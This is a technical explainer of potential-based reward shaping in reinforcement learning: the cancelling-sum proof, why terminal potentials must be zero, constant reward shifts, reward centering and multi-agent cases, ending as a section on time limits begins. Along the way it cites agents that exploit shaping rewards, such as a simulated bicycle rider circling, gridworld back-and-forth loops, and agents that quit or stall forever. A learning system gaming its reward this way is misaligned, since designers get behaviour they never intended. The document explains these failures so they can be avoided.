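# How terminal states, time limits and discount mismatch break potential-based reward shaping

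## The shaping guarantee and the sum behind it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. When a task rarely gives rewards, designers often add extra ones to guide the agent, which is called reward shaping. Potential-based reward shaping is the standard safe form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that it leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The proof relies on a sum in which almost every term cancels, and code that looks right can easily prevent this cancellation.

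### States, rewards and a corridor

A *state* describes the agent's situation, such as the position of the pieces on a board. At each step the agent chooses an *action*. The environment then moves it to a new state, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that may be negative. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state. An *episode* is one run of the task from a starting state to the point where it stops, though some tasks never stop. The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, which assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

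Suppose an agent is in a corridor of 50 cells, and the state is its distance d from the goal. The agent starts at d = 50 and has three actions. *Forward* lowers d by one, and the step that reaches the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. *Stay* gives 0 and leaves the agent where it is. *Quit* gives 0 and ends the episode immediately. The goal and the state that follows quitting are both *terminal states*, meaning that the task itself is over and no further reward can follow. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) models a terminal state as one that leads only back to itself, with zero reward each time, so that the same mathematics covers tasks that end and tasks that do not.

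Agents usually prefer reward sooner. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how strongly: the agent multiplies a reward that lies k steps in the future by γ^k. In the corridor γ = 0.99, so a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its face value. The *return* of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An agent that walks straight to the goal receives its 10 on the fiftieth step, 49 steps after the first, so its return is 10 × 0.99^49 = 6.11. An agent that quits or stays put forever has a return of 0.

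The *value function* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The *Q-function* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. An *optimal* policy has the highest expected return, and an agent with the optimal Q-function can act optimally by choosing the action with the largest Q in each state. At the start of the corridor, the optimal Q-values are 6.11 for forward, 6.05 for stay (the same walk, started one step later) and 0 for quit.

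### Why designers add rewards

The corridor is easy only for an agent that knows where the goal is. To reach it, an untrained agent that picks among the three actions at random must choose forward before quit in each of fifty consecutive cells, which happens in about one episode in 10^15. Until it reaches the goal, every return is zero and the agent has nothing to learn from. Some reward for progress along the way would help a great deal.

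An agent may learn to collect the shaping reward instead of completing the task. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm found this in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for riding towards the goal without penalising it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their description, which Klassen (2016) quotes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

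Klassen's slides reduce the bicycle to a short line of positions. Each step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If each step in the right direction also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward yields 2 and a step back yields −1. A rider who goes back and forth then gains 1 per round trip, without limit, and has no reason to finish. Subtracting 3 for each step back fixes this. A step forward still yields 2, but a step back now yields −4, so a round trip yields −2, as it did before the bonus.

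The same fault appears in modern learners trained on gridworlds. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) tested a bonus that rewarded every move closer to the goal and did not penalise moves away. They calculated that repeatedly stepping back and forth between two neighbouring cells, a six-action cycle including turns, would earn about 2.0 in discounted bonus, while reaching the goal earns at most 1. No agent learned the task in 20 training runs with this bonus.

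### The theorem of 1999

The general form of the repair starts from a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state a number, usually a guess at how promising the state is. The *shaping reward* for moving from state s to state s' is the discounted change in potential,

F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s),

and the agent trains on the task's own reward plus F. Moves towards promising states earn something and moves away from them lose it again. The discount factor in front of Φ(s') looks like a detail, but the proof fails without it.

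Practitioners rely on the sufficiency half of the theorem, which guarantees that, for any function Φ, the policies that are optimal with the shaping reward are exactly those that are optimal without it. This property is called *policy invariance*. A poor potential may slow learning badly, but an agent that learned the shaped task perfectly would still act optimally in the original task.

The necessity half concerns every other kind of added reward. Ng and colleagues showed that a transformation outside this form (apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive constant, which is harmless) may produce suboptimal policies unless the designer knows something further about the task. A short argument shows where the potential comes from. Take a task that pays zero everywhere and in which each action leads to one known next state. Every policy is then optimal, since all of them earn nothing. An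 added reward F that preserves the set of optimal policies has to preserve this tie, so all the actions in a state s must be worth the same shaped amount V'(s):

F(s, s') + γV'(s') = V'(s).

Solving for F gives V'(s) − γV'(s'), which is the potential form with Φ = −V'. V' is zero in a terminal state because nothing follows it, so Φ must be zero there too.

Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that necessity means only that no other form is safe for *all* possible dynamics; other safe forms exist for a restricted class of tasks. However, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) proved in *Calculus on MDPs* that even if the designer already knows that certain moves are impossible, the potential form remains the only safe addition as long as different actions could lead to different next states wherever more than one next state is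 possible.

The implementation errors all violate assumptions of the proof. The potential Φ must be a fixed function of the state, and F must use the same γ that the agent uses to discount its rewards. Either γ must be below 1 or, in the undiscounted case that Klassen sets out, there must be a state that no agent can leave, that gives no further reward, and that every policy eventually reaches with probability 1. Bahrpeyma lists two more conditions, which later authors spelled out. In a task that never ends, the potential must be bounded, meaning that its size never exceeds some fixed number. This is always true with finitely many states, as in the corridor. In a task that ends, any shaping term left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions.

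### The sum that cancels

Suppose that an episode lasts T steps and passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The shaping reward on step t is γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t), and its contribution to the return carries the discount γ^t. Written out step by step, the contributions are:

| Step | Discounted shaping reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| 1 | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| 2 | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |
| … | … |
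| T − 1 | γ^T Φ(s_T) − γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1}) |

Each state between the first and the last appears twice. The agent gains γΦ(s₁) on arriving in s₁ and loses the same γΦ(s₁) on leaving it; it gains γ²Φ(s₂) on arriving in s₂ and loses γ²Φ(s₂) on leaving. The amounts match only because the discount inside F is the same as the discount between one step and the next. After the cancelling, two terms remain:

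sum of discounted shaping rewards = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The shaped return is therefore the ordinary return plus γ^T Φ(s_T) minus Φ(s₀). In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) derived this form for episodes of finite length. Jenner and colleagues compare the result to a conservative force such as gravity, where the energy a climber spends against the force depends on the heights of the two endpoints, not the route between them. With discounting, the shaping contribution also depends on the number of steps.

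The sum holds for every path, whatever policy produced it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use this to extend the guarantee to agents that observe only part of the state. The original theorem covers only policies that know the full state.

Of the two remaining terms, Φ(s₀) depends only on the starting state, which is set before the agent acts. Subtracting it changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't affect how the policies rank. The same is true of average returns if the environment draws the starting state at random.

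The other remainder, γ^T Φ(s_T), is the *boundary term*. Unlike the first, it depends on the agent's actions, which decide both where the episode stops and how long it takes to get there. In an endless task the boundary term disappears, because γ^T shrinks towards zero as T grows and the potential is bounded. If γ = 1, γ^T does not shrink. If γ = 0.99 but the potential is unbounded and rises by a factor of 1/0.99 at every step, the product stays at its starting level forever. And if the episode stops after finitely many steps, γ^T is still positive. With γ = 0.99, it is 0.605 after the 50 steps of the corridor, so about 60% of the last state's potential would still be in the return. After the 324 steps that Khabibullaev and Dandekar allow in their experiments, it is about 0.04.

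For finite episodes, the proof needs more than cancelling terms. *PlatoLTL* (2026), a paper on training agents to carry out tasks specified in temporal logic, restates the theorem for a bounded potential and treats finite episodes separately. The term left over after cancelling depends on the trajectory and would bias the policy, so the method sets the potential to zero where an episode terminates.

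### What shaping does to values

The same sum, started from an arbitrary state s instead of the beginning of an episode, gives the effect of shaping on the value function. Provided that no boundary term is left, everything that the shaping will ever pay from s onwards comes to −Φ(s). Hence

V'(s) = V(s) − Φ(s) and Q'(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where the primes mark the shaped task. The second equation contains the whole guarantee. Φ(s) does not depend on a, so shaping moves the values of all the actions in a state up or down together, and the action that was best is still best.

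Klassen sets out a proof that reaches the same result without following any trajectory. The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation, which equates the value of an action with its expected immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state:

Q(s, a) = E[ R + γ max Q(s', a') ].

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, add γΦ(s') and subtract it again inside the maximum, which changes nothing overall:

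Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s', a') − Φ(s')) ].

The terms after R are now the shaping reward F, so this is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, with Q − Φ in place of its Q-function. In the discounted case, that equation has only one bounded solution, so Q − Φ is the optimal Q-function of the shaped task.

The identity holds for any policy, optimal or not. A policy therefore falls short of the optimum by the same amount in the shaped task as in the original, so an agent that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original. This matters more in practice than the statement about optimal policies, since trained agents are seldom exactly optimal.

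The identity also shows that the ideal potential Φ is the optimal value function, which makes the shaped optimal value zero in every state. In the corridor, the optimal value at distance d is 10 × 0.99^(d−1). With this potential, each step forward gives a total reward of zero, while staying or quitting gives a negative total reward, so the agent could tell the right action from the wrong ones after a single step. Designers do not have the optimal value function, but an estimate of it, such as one based on distance, is a sensible potential for the same reason.

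Adding a shaping reward to Q-learning is equivalent to changing its starting Q-values, which helps explain the guarantee. Q-learning keeps a table of estimated Q-values and, after each step, moves the entry for the action just taken some way towards the reward received plus γ times the highest entry for the next state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two such learners. One receives the shaping reward. The other receives none, but each of its entries for a state s starts out higher by Φ(s) than the first learner's. Given the same experiences, the two make identical corrections at every step. The shaping reward adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the first learner's correction. The second learner's starting values add the same amount, because the next state's entry contributes γΦ(s') and the current entry, which is subtracted, contributes −Φ(s).

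The two learners' Q-tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The learners therefore behave alike if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state, as the common selection rules do. Shaping is then equivalent to an initial guess at the values, which the learner corrects with experience. The shaping guarantee does not help with choosing this guess, but Wiewiora warns that in goal-seeking tasks, starting below the true values can make the search for the goal exponentially long in the size of the problem. In deterministic tasks, starting above them keeps the search manageable.

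Wiewiora's argument extends to Sarsa and other methods that learn from the difference between successive estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions against applying it without qualification to neural networks, or to agents whose choices depend on the absolute level of the values.

### The corridor with correct shaping

Two potentials are natural choices for the corridor. One is −d, the negative of the distance to the goal, which rises from −50 at the start to −1 in the last cell before the goal. The other is 50 − d, the number of cells already covered, which rises from 0 to 49. They differ by 50 in every nonterminal cell, and both are zero in the two terminal states, as the guarantee requires.

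With the potential −d, a step forward from distance d earns a shaping reward of −0.99(d − 1) + d, or 0.99 + 0.01d, which is 1.49 on the first step and 1.00 on the last. The discounted sum of these rewards over the walk is exactly 50, the negative of the starting potential. The goal's own reward still adds 6.11, so the total is 56.11.

Quitting at the start moves the agent from a potential of −50 to a potential of 0, which earns 50 immediately. Staying earns −0.99 × 50 + 50 = 0.5 per step, which, discounted at 0.99, adds up to 0.5 / 0.01 = 50 over an infinite run. Mixed behaviour earns the same total. For example, an agent that walks 25 cells and then quits earns 30.55 on the way and 19.45 when it quits, after discounting.

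| Behaviour | No shaping | Shaping with −d | Shaping with 50 − d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the goal | 6.11 | 56.11 | 6.11 |
| Quit at once | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Stay forever | 0 | 50 | 0 |

Walking beats both quitting and staying by 6.11 in every column. The agent receives 50 whatever it does, and only the timing differs, so a reward of 50 for giving up is harmless even if it looks alarming in a training log. With 50 − d, the starting potential is zero, so the shaped returns equal the unshaped ones. This agrees with Khabibullaev and Dandekar's general result that raising the potential by a constant c in all non-terminal states lowers the discounted shaping sum by c for every episode that ends in a terminal state. Here c is 50, so the return from walking falls from 56.11 to 6.11.

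The half point for staying shows that a loop can earn shaping reward. The guarantee is sometimes described as ruling this out, which Bahrpeyma notes is too strong. A loop of L steps that starts and ends in the same state s earns (γ^L − 1)Φ(s), which is positive whenever Φ(s) is negative. However, the agent cannot gain overall by looping. If it stays for one step at the start, it gains 0.5, but the remaining 50 of shaping comes a step later and is discounted to 49.5. The total is still 50, and the 10 at the goal also comes a step later.

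All of this arithmetic depends on four conditions that the code has to meet.

1. The potential counts as zero in every terminal state, so that no boundary term is left there.
2. When a time limit cuts an episode off in a state from which the task could have continued, the learner still credits that state with the shaped value of what would have followed.
3. The shaping code uses the agent's own γ, because any other discount adds a multiple of the potential to the reward at every step.
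4. The potential depends on the current state alone and stays fixed during training, unless the code handles the change in a way that keeps the sum intact.

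## Setting the potential at terminal states

The boundary term γ^T Φ(s_T) depends on the agent's actions, so a nonzero potential in a terminal state rewards or penalizes the agent for ending the episode there.

Designers rarely intend to give terminal states a nonzero potential. They usually write the potential as a formula that covers every state or train a neural network to produce it, and Grześ points out that such a function is often nonzero everywhere. The code then evaluates it on the last state of an episode as it does on any other.

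### Two goals and a wrong choice

Grześ demonstrates the fault with a single decision. From a state with a potential of 0, one action leads to goal 1, which gives no reward and has a potential of 1000. The other leads to goal 2, which gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Both goals end the episode, so goal 2 is the right choice because it gives the larger reward.

With shaping, the agent receives 1000γ for entering goal 1 and 100 + 10γ for entering goal 2. Goal 1 gives the larger reward when 990γ > 100, which means any γ above 10/99, or about 0.10. Designers almost always use a much higher discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the agent receives 990 for entering goal 1, the wrong goal, and 109.9 for entering goal 2. The potentials in this example are extreme, but Grześ notes that for any fixed γ there are potentials that reverse the choice.

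In his doctoral thesis of 2010, Grześ had proposed giving no shaping reward at all on the step into a goal. This keeps the goal's potential out of the sum. However, the last shaping reward also contains −Φ(s_{T−1}), which should cancel what the agent gained by arriving in the state before the goal. Without it, the shaping rewards add up to

γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1}) − Φ(s₀),

so the boundary term has only moved back by one state. To see the harm, put one extra state in front of each goal and give it that goal's potential, 1000 or 10. The agent now earns 1000γ on the way to goal 1 and nothing on entering it. On the way to goal 2 it earns 10γ and then 100, which comes one step later and so counts as 100γ. The totals are 1000γ and 110γ, and the wrong goal wins for every positive γ.

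Keeping the last shaping reward and setting Φ to zero in the goal fixes the problem. The last step then contributes −Φ(s_{T−1}), which cancels the shaping reward the agent had accumulated. In the version with extra states, the agent gains 1000γ on the way to goal 1 and loses 1000γ on entering it, for a total of 0. Going to goal 2 gives 10γ − 10γ + 100γ, which is the unshaped return of 100γ. The same happens in the corridor with the potential 50 − d. An agent that has walked to the last cell has collected 29.94 in discounted shaping reward, and the step into the goal subtracts 29.94.

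The 1999 paper also has a condition on goal states that is easy to confuse with this one. Ng and colleagues required the shaping rewards in goal states, meaning the rewards for moves that start from a goal, to be zero when γ = 1. This is reasonable because no agent acts after reaching a goal. But the condition doesn't restrict the goal's potential, which enters the return one step earlier, on the move into the goal. If the agent could stay in a goal g, each further step with γ = 1 would earn Φ(g) − Φ(g) = 0 for any value of Φ(g). The potentials 1000 and 10 therefore satisfy the condition and still send the agent to the wrong goal.

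In the slides for his 2017 paper, Grześ sets the three conditions side by side. They leave different amounts in the shaped return, apart from the harmless −Φ(s₀):

| Condition | Source | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping reward for moves out of a goal | Ng and colleagues, 1999 | γ^T Φ(s_T) |
| No shaping reward for the move into a goal | Grześ, 2010 | γ^(T−1) Φ(s_{T−1}) |
| Zero potential in the goal | Grześ, 2017 | Nothing |

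In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from a model's judgements about which of two images is closer to the goal. They define it as 0 in terminal states and, elsewhere, as 0.9 times a number between 0 and 1. The factor 0.9 keeps the reward for the final step positive. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 in their tasks, and the last shaping reward is −Φ(s_{T−1}), so with a potential below 0.9 the final step still earns more than 0.1. The optimal policy would be the same without this factor, but a negative reward on the final step might discourage an agent that has just begun to learn.

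### The end as a state occupied forever

The zero may look like a convention, but it follows from the theorem for endless tasks. As Skalse and colleagues do, treat a terminal state as one that the agent occupies forever at zero reward. If the shaping code kept running there, each further step would start and end in s_T and would earn

γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T) = (γ − 1)Φ(s_T).

For a positive potential this is a small loss at every step. The losses begin at step T, so their discounted sum is

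γ^T (γ − 1)Φ(s_T) × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = γ^T (γ − 1)Φ(s_T) / (1 − γ) = −γ^T Φ(s_T).

Setting the terminal potential to zero cancels the boundary term exactly. In the endless version of the task, the terminal potential can have any value, because the agent receives it as shaping reward on arrival and the shaping rewards on later steps cancel it. Real training code resets the environment when the episode ends, so the agent keeps the reward from arrival and never receives the later ones that would cancel it.

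A programmer can fix this in two equivalent ways. One is to add all the shaping rewards that would have followed termination to the reward for the final step. Discounted to that step, they sum to −γΦ(s_T), which changes the last shaping reward from γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1}) to −Φ(s_{T−1}). The other is to set the terminal potential to zero, which gives −Φ(s_{T−1}) directly.

The derivation needs γ below 1. At γ = 1, every shaping reward after the terminal state is zero, so the agent would keep all of Φ(s_T) even if the code ran forever. The 1999 condition therefore does not help in the two-goal example, and undiscounted tasks need a rule about the potential itself.

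### Leaving too early and staying too long

A positive terminal potential encourages the agent to end the episode, and a negative one discourages it. Suppose an agent earns 0.1 per step while it stays in a task, with γ = 0.99. Staying forever is worth 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. The agent can also take an exit that ends the episode with no reward, so it should never leave. But if the exit has a potential of 12, leaving is worth 0.99 × 12 = 11.88, and the agent leaves at once. (The potential of the starting state lowers both values equally.) In the endless version of the task, the agent would lose 0.12 per step after leaving. Those losses are worth −11.88 in total, so the exit would again be worth 0.

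With both signs reversed, the agent loses 0.1 per step, so staying forever is worth −10 and it should leave immediately. But if the exit has a potential of −12, leaving is worth −11.88, so the agent stays.

Both errors can arise in the corridor from small decisions about the potential. Suppose the code computes the terminal potential from the last observed distance. An agent that quits at the start then ends with the potential of the starting cell, and an agent that reaches the goal ends with the potential at d = 0. One designer wants large positive values and uses 150 − d. Another has a sensor that measures the distance to a wall 11 cells behind the goal, so the potential is −d − 11. These potentials differ only by constants from the two that worked earlier.

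| Potential | At the end | Walk to the goal | Quit at once | Stay forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 − d | Last observed value | −3.14 | −1.00 | −100.00 |
| 150 − d | Zero | −93.89 | −100.00 | −100.00 |
| −d − 11 | Last observed value | 60.46 | 0.61 | 61.00 |
| −d − 11 | Zero | 67.11 | 61.00 | 61.00 |

With the potential 150 − d and no zeroing at terminal states, the agent does best by quitting at once. The potential is 100 at the starting cell and 150 at the goal, but discounting over the 50-step walk reduces the 150 to 90.75. With −d − 11 and no zeroing, the agent does best by never finishing. The goal gives a reward of 10, but its potential of −11 subtracts 0.99 × 11 = 10.89 on arrival. Once the code sets the potential to zero in both terminal states, walking to the goal is better than quitting or never finishing by 6.11 under either formula, as in the unshaped task.

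### One constant at every terminal state

If every terminal state had the same potential C, the agent could no longer gain by choosing among them. At γ = 1, this is enough to preserve the ranking of policies, provided that every policy eventually ends the episode, because the boundary term is then C for every policy.

Grześ reaches this result differently, by writing the search for the best policy as a linear programme. The variables are the expected numbers of times that the agent takes each action in each state. The agent must leave each nonterminal state as often as it enters it, so the potentials of these states cancel, apart from the fixed starting term. The remaining term is the sum of the goals' potentials, each weighted by the probability that the episode ends at that goal. These probabilities add up to 1, so if every goal has the same potential C, the sum is C for every policy. If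 the potentials differ, the optimiser can raise the sum by shifting probability towards the goals with higher potentials.

The condition that the episode ends is easy to overlook. In an undiscounted corridor, an agent that stays forever never ends the episode and earns 0. If C = −11, an agent that walks to the goal earns 10 − 11 = −1, again leaving out the starting potential, so staying is better.

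With discounting, a shared constant C is no longer neutral even if all policies end, because the boundary term γ^T C depends on the episode length T. A positive C favors ending sooner, and a negative C favors ending later. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, walking from the start has a value of 6.11 + 0.605C, quitting at once has a value of 0.99C, and staying forever has a value of 0. Walking remains the best policy only if C lies between −10.10 and 15.87. Above that range the best policy is to quit at once, and below it the best policy is to stay forever.

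The safe range for C depends on the task. If the corridor had 200 cells instead of 50, the discounted reward for reaching the goal would be 1.35, and any C above 1.58 would make the agent quit. A constant that is harmless in a short test environment can therefore change the optimal policy in a longer one, and only zero is safe for every length and reward.

### Constants added to the reward

The same error can occur in code that contains no potential at all. Designers often add a constant c to every reward, for example to make rewards mostly positive or to centre them around zero. In a task that never ends this is harmless, since it adds c / (1 − γ) to every return. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a shift is itself a case of potential-based shaping, with the constant potential

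Φ = c / (γ − 1).

With the constant potential Φ = c / (γ − 1), the shaping reward is γΦ − Φ = (γ − 1)Φ = c, so adding c to the reward is equivalent to potential-based shaping on every step between nonterminal states. On the step into a terminal state, where the potential has to be zero, the correct shaping reward is −Φ, or c / (1 − γ), which is 100 times c at γ = 0.99. Code that adds c on the last step has in effect given every terminal state the potential c / (γ − 1) instead of zero.

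The limits for C in the corridor therefore give limits for c. A penalty of 0.16 per step corresponds to a terminal potential of 16, just above the upper limit, and a bonus of 0.11 per step corresponds to −11, just below the lower limit.

| Added to each reward | Equivalent terminal potential | Walk to the goal | Quit at once | Stay forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.16 | 16 | −0.21 | −0.16 | −16.00 |
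| −0.15 | 15 | 0.19 | −0.15 | −15.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.11 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | −10 | 10.06 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| 0.11 | −11 | 10.46 | 0.11 | 11.00 |

Changing the penalty by 0.01 makes the agent give up at the start, and changing the bonus by 0.01 makes it stay in the corridor forever. A designer may want a time penalty because speed matters in the task, but it is a mistake to treat the constant as a neutral adjustment.

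Müller and Kudenko find this mistake in earlier work by Sun and colleagues, who treated a constant reward shift as equivalent to starting a learner with optimistic or pessimistic values. That equivalence fails on steps into terminal states, so the shift can change the optimal policy in episodic tasks. Müller and Kudenko also use a shift, to match the shaping rewards to the learner's starting values, but they apply it only to the potential of nonterminal states, which preserves the optimal policy. They warn that this may add a large bonus or penalty to the last step of each episode, which can distort exploration early in training.

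#### Reward centering

Some algorithms shift rewards automatically. Reward centering, for example, subtracts a running estimate b of the average reward from every reward. It was developed for tasks that never end, where it removes a large offset from the value function and can speed up learning. *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* (De Asis, Elsayed and He, 2026) adapts it to episodic tasks by treating it as shaping with the constant potential b / (1 − γ). With the potential set to zero in terminal states, the shaping reward is −b on ordinary steps and −b / (1 − γ) on the last one. Equivalently, the learner can subtract b on every step and give terminal states a value of −b / (1 − γ) instead of 0. As in the endless-state argument, this value is the discounted sum of subtracting b on every step after the end.

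In one of their test tasks, an agent crosses a 10-by-10 grid with γ = 0.9, and the episode ends in the far corner. Each step has a reward of −1, so the average reward is also −1. Centering without the correction would turn every reward into 0, and the agent would have no reason to reach the corner. With the correction, the last step has a reward of −1 + 10 = 9 and all the others have 0. An episode of T steps then has a return of 9 × 0.9^(T−1). This is exactly 10 more than its original return, so the shortest path is still the best.

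The formula divides by 1 − γ, so it fails at γ = 1. For undiscounted episodes, De Asis and colleagues use the potential b instead. The learner then subtracts (1 − γ)b on every step before the last, which is zero when γ = 1, and b on the last step. For linear value functions, they also prove that learning remains sound while b changes, by showing that b acts like an extra learned weight shared by all nonterminal states.

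In their experiments, corrected centering clearly improved Q-learning on this grid, but made little difference when the only reward was 1 at the end. It also helped in four of five small Atari-like games and two of five simulated locomotion tasks, and did about as well as the uncentered learner in the rest. These comparisons slightly favour centering, because it has an extra step size that they tuned, and setting that step size to zero recovers the uncentered learner. The experiments show that the corrected method is useful, but they did not run centering without the terminal correction, so the case for the correction itself rests on the proof.

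#### Rewards with a fixed sign

A learned reward can contain a hidden constant if it is always positive or always negative. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent earns reward for behaviour that a second network cannot distinguish from an expert's. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) trace a bias of this kind to the choice of reward function. They distinguish environments where the agent has to survive from those where it has to complete a task, and sketch why existing reward functions fail in task-completion environments with several terminal states.

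There is a close parallel in language models. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for each token (a word or piece of a word) with the logarithm of the probability a fine-tuned model gives it. This reward is never positive, so each additional token can only lower the total, and the model can stop the losses by producing the token that ends the text. The incentive to stop comes from the sign of the reward. There is no boundary term, because the paper's derivation sets the value of the final state to zero.

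Li and colleagues remove most of the offset by subtracting the same logarithm under a half-trained version of the model. Without this subtraction, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against its fine-tuned version on AlpacaEval, judged by GPT-4o, fell from 60.6 to 49.8 per cent. The other three models they tested also got worse. Li and colleagues attribute these declines to a bias towards short answers. Their ablation reports win rates and quality scores but not answer lengths, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

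The problem disappears when all episodes have the same length, because adding a constant to the reward then changes every return by the same amount. The developers of imitation, an open-source library for imitation and reward learning, strongly recommend evaluating such algorithms only in environments with a fixed episode length. Otherwise, the timing of an episode's end can give the agent information about the task that the learned reward does not contain.

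### Terminal potentials with several agents

When several agents learn together, there is usually no single optimal policy for shaping to preserve. Theorists look instead at *Nash equilibria*, combinations of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. Earlier work had shown that potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria in endless discounted games, but Grześ shows that a terminal potential can add a new equilibrium.

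His example is a coordination game in which two agents share a reward and make two moves each. The first agent's opening move chooses between a safe branch and a risky one. The safe branch leads to a reward of 9 whatever happens next. In the risky branch, both agents choose between actions a and b, and the reward is 10 if they match and −10 if they don't. No equilibrium of the original game ends in a mismatch, because the first agent could switch to the safe branch.

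Grześ stops the game after two moves and gives the mismatch state a potential of M and all other states a potential of zero. Reaching a mismatch is then worth −10 + γM, while an agent that changes its action to match the other gets 10. A mismatch therefore becomes an equilibrium once M exceeds 20/γ, or about 20.2 at γ = 0.99. Beyond that point, the best outcome of the original game stops being an equilibrium, because an agent would gain by breaking the match. Setting the potential to zero in all the final states restores the original equilibria.

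### Keeping a terminal potential on purpose

The zero rule preserves the optimal policy by removing the potential from the return entirely. Some designers want to keep part of it because it can guide exploration.

One such case is R-max, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with it. R-max treats a state as unknown until it has tried the actions there often enough, and it assumes that unknown states lead to the highest possible return, which makes the agent seek them out. A plan stops when it reaches an unknown state, so the planner treats that state as terminal. Grześ shows that if all unknown states had a potential of zero, the agent would explore exactly as it would without shaping, however informative the potential was. He therefore allows any non-negative potential in unknown states, which directs the agent to the promising ones first, and requires zero only in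 known states where the task really ends. R-max keeps its guarantees under this rule because a non-negative potential can only make unknown states look better. The exception lasts only until a state becomes known.

Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, go further and keep nonzero potentials at the end of ordinary episodes. They first solve a simplified version of the task, such as a map of rooms instead of individual cells, and use the value function of that solution as the potential for the full task. They object to setting the potential to zero at the end because, when the only reward is at the goal, every episode that misses the goal then has the same return, −Φ(s₀), however close the agent came.

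The corridor illustrates the objection. With the potential −d, correctly set to zero at terminal states, every failed episode returns 50, wherever the agent quits. With the potential 50 − d, computed from the last observed distance, quitting at once returns 0, quitting after 25 cells returns 19.25, and quitting in the last cell returns 29.65. Reaching the goal returns 36.36. Failed episodes now return more the further the agent gets, and in this case reaching the goal is still the best policy.

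In general it will not be, so Cipollone and colleagues train two learners on the same experience. One receives the shaped reward, including the terminal potential, and chooses the actions. The other receives only the task's own reward and never acts during training, but they keep its policy at the end. They prove that this policy converges to the optimum of the original task, however misleading the potential is.

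In a navigation task with eight rooms, an agent with nonzero final potentials learned noticeably faster than an agent with zeros, although both used the same potential elsewhere. However, episodes in this task that don't reach the goal end at a time limit, which raises separate questions about how the learner should treat the final state. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about true endings such as quitting.

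The method needs twice as many learners, and the second must be *off-policy*, meaning that it can learn the best policy from actions that another policy chose. The proof also assumes that the acting learner keeps trying every action in every state, and it guarantees convergence only in the limit.

How long this takes depends on how badly the potential misleads the acting learner. In Grześ's two-goal example, that learner would settle on goal 1. If it picks one of the two actions at random 10 per cent of the time, it reaches goal 2 in about 5 per cent of episodes, which is enough for the second learner to discover that goal 2 is better. But if reaching the better goal required ten such deviations in a row, the probability of this happening in an episode would be about 1 in 10^13.

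Cipollone and colleagues limit this danger with a bound on how much worse the acting learner's ideal policy can be in the original task:

2|S̄|(ε + γν) / (1 − γ)².

Here |S̄| is the number of states in the simplified task, ε measures how differently the acting learner's ideal policy and the true optimal policy move between those states, and ν measures how much the true values vary where one region borders another. The bound is very loose for typical discount factors. With ten simplified states and γ = 0.99, it multiplies ε + γν by 200,000. The agent can collect only a single reward of 1 in these tasks, so the loss can never exceed 1, and the bound is informative only if ε + γν is below 0.000005.

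In practice the method worked even with worse simplifications than that. When Cipollone and colleagues added passages to the simplified map that did not exist in the real one, learning slowed but still reached the desired policy. A designer who uses an on-policy learner, or trains only one learner, lacks this safeguard and should set the terminal potential to zero.

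## Shaping episodes that a time limit cuts off

Most training code stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, even if the task could have continued. The right potential for the state where the episode stops depends on whether the time limit is part of the task and on how the learner handles the last step.

### Two meanings of a time limit

Some time limits, called task limits here, are part of the task. A football team that is behind has to score before the final whistle, because nothing it does afterwards counts. Other limits, called training limits here, are only a convenience of training. A walking robot should be able to walk indefinitely, but its designers may restart it every few hundred steps so that it experiences many different situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the two kinds need different treatment.

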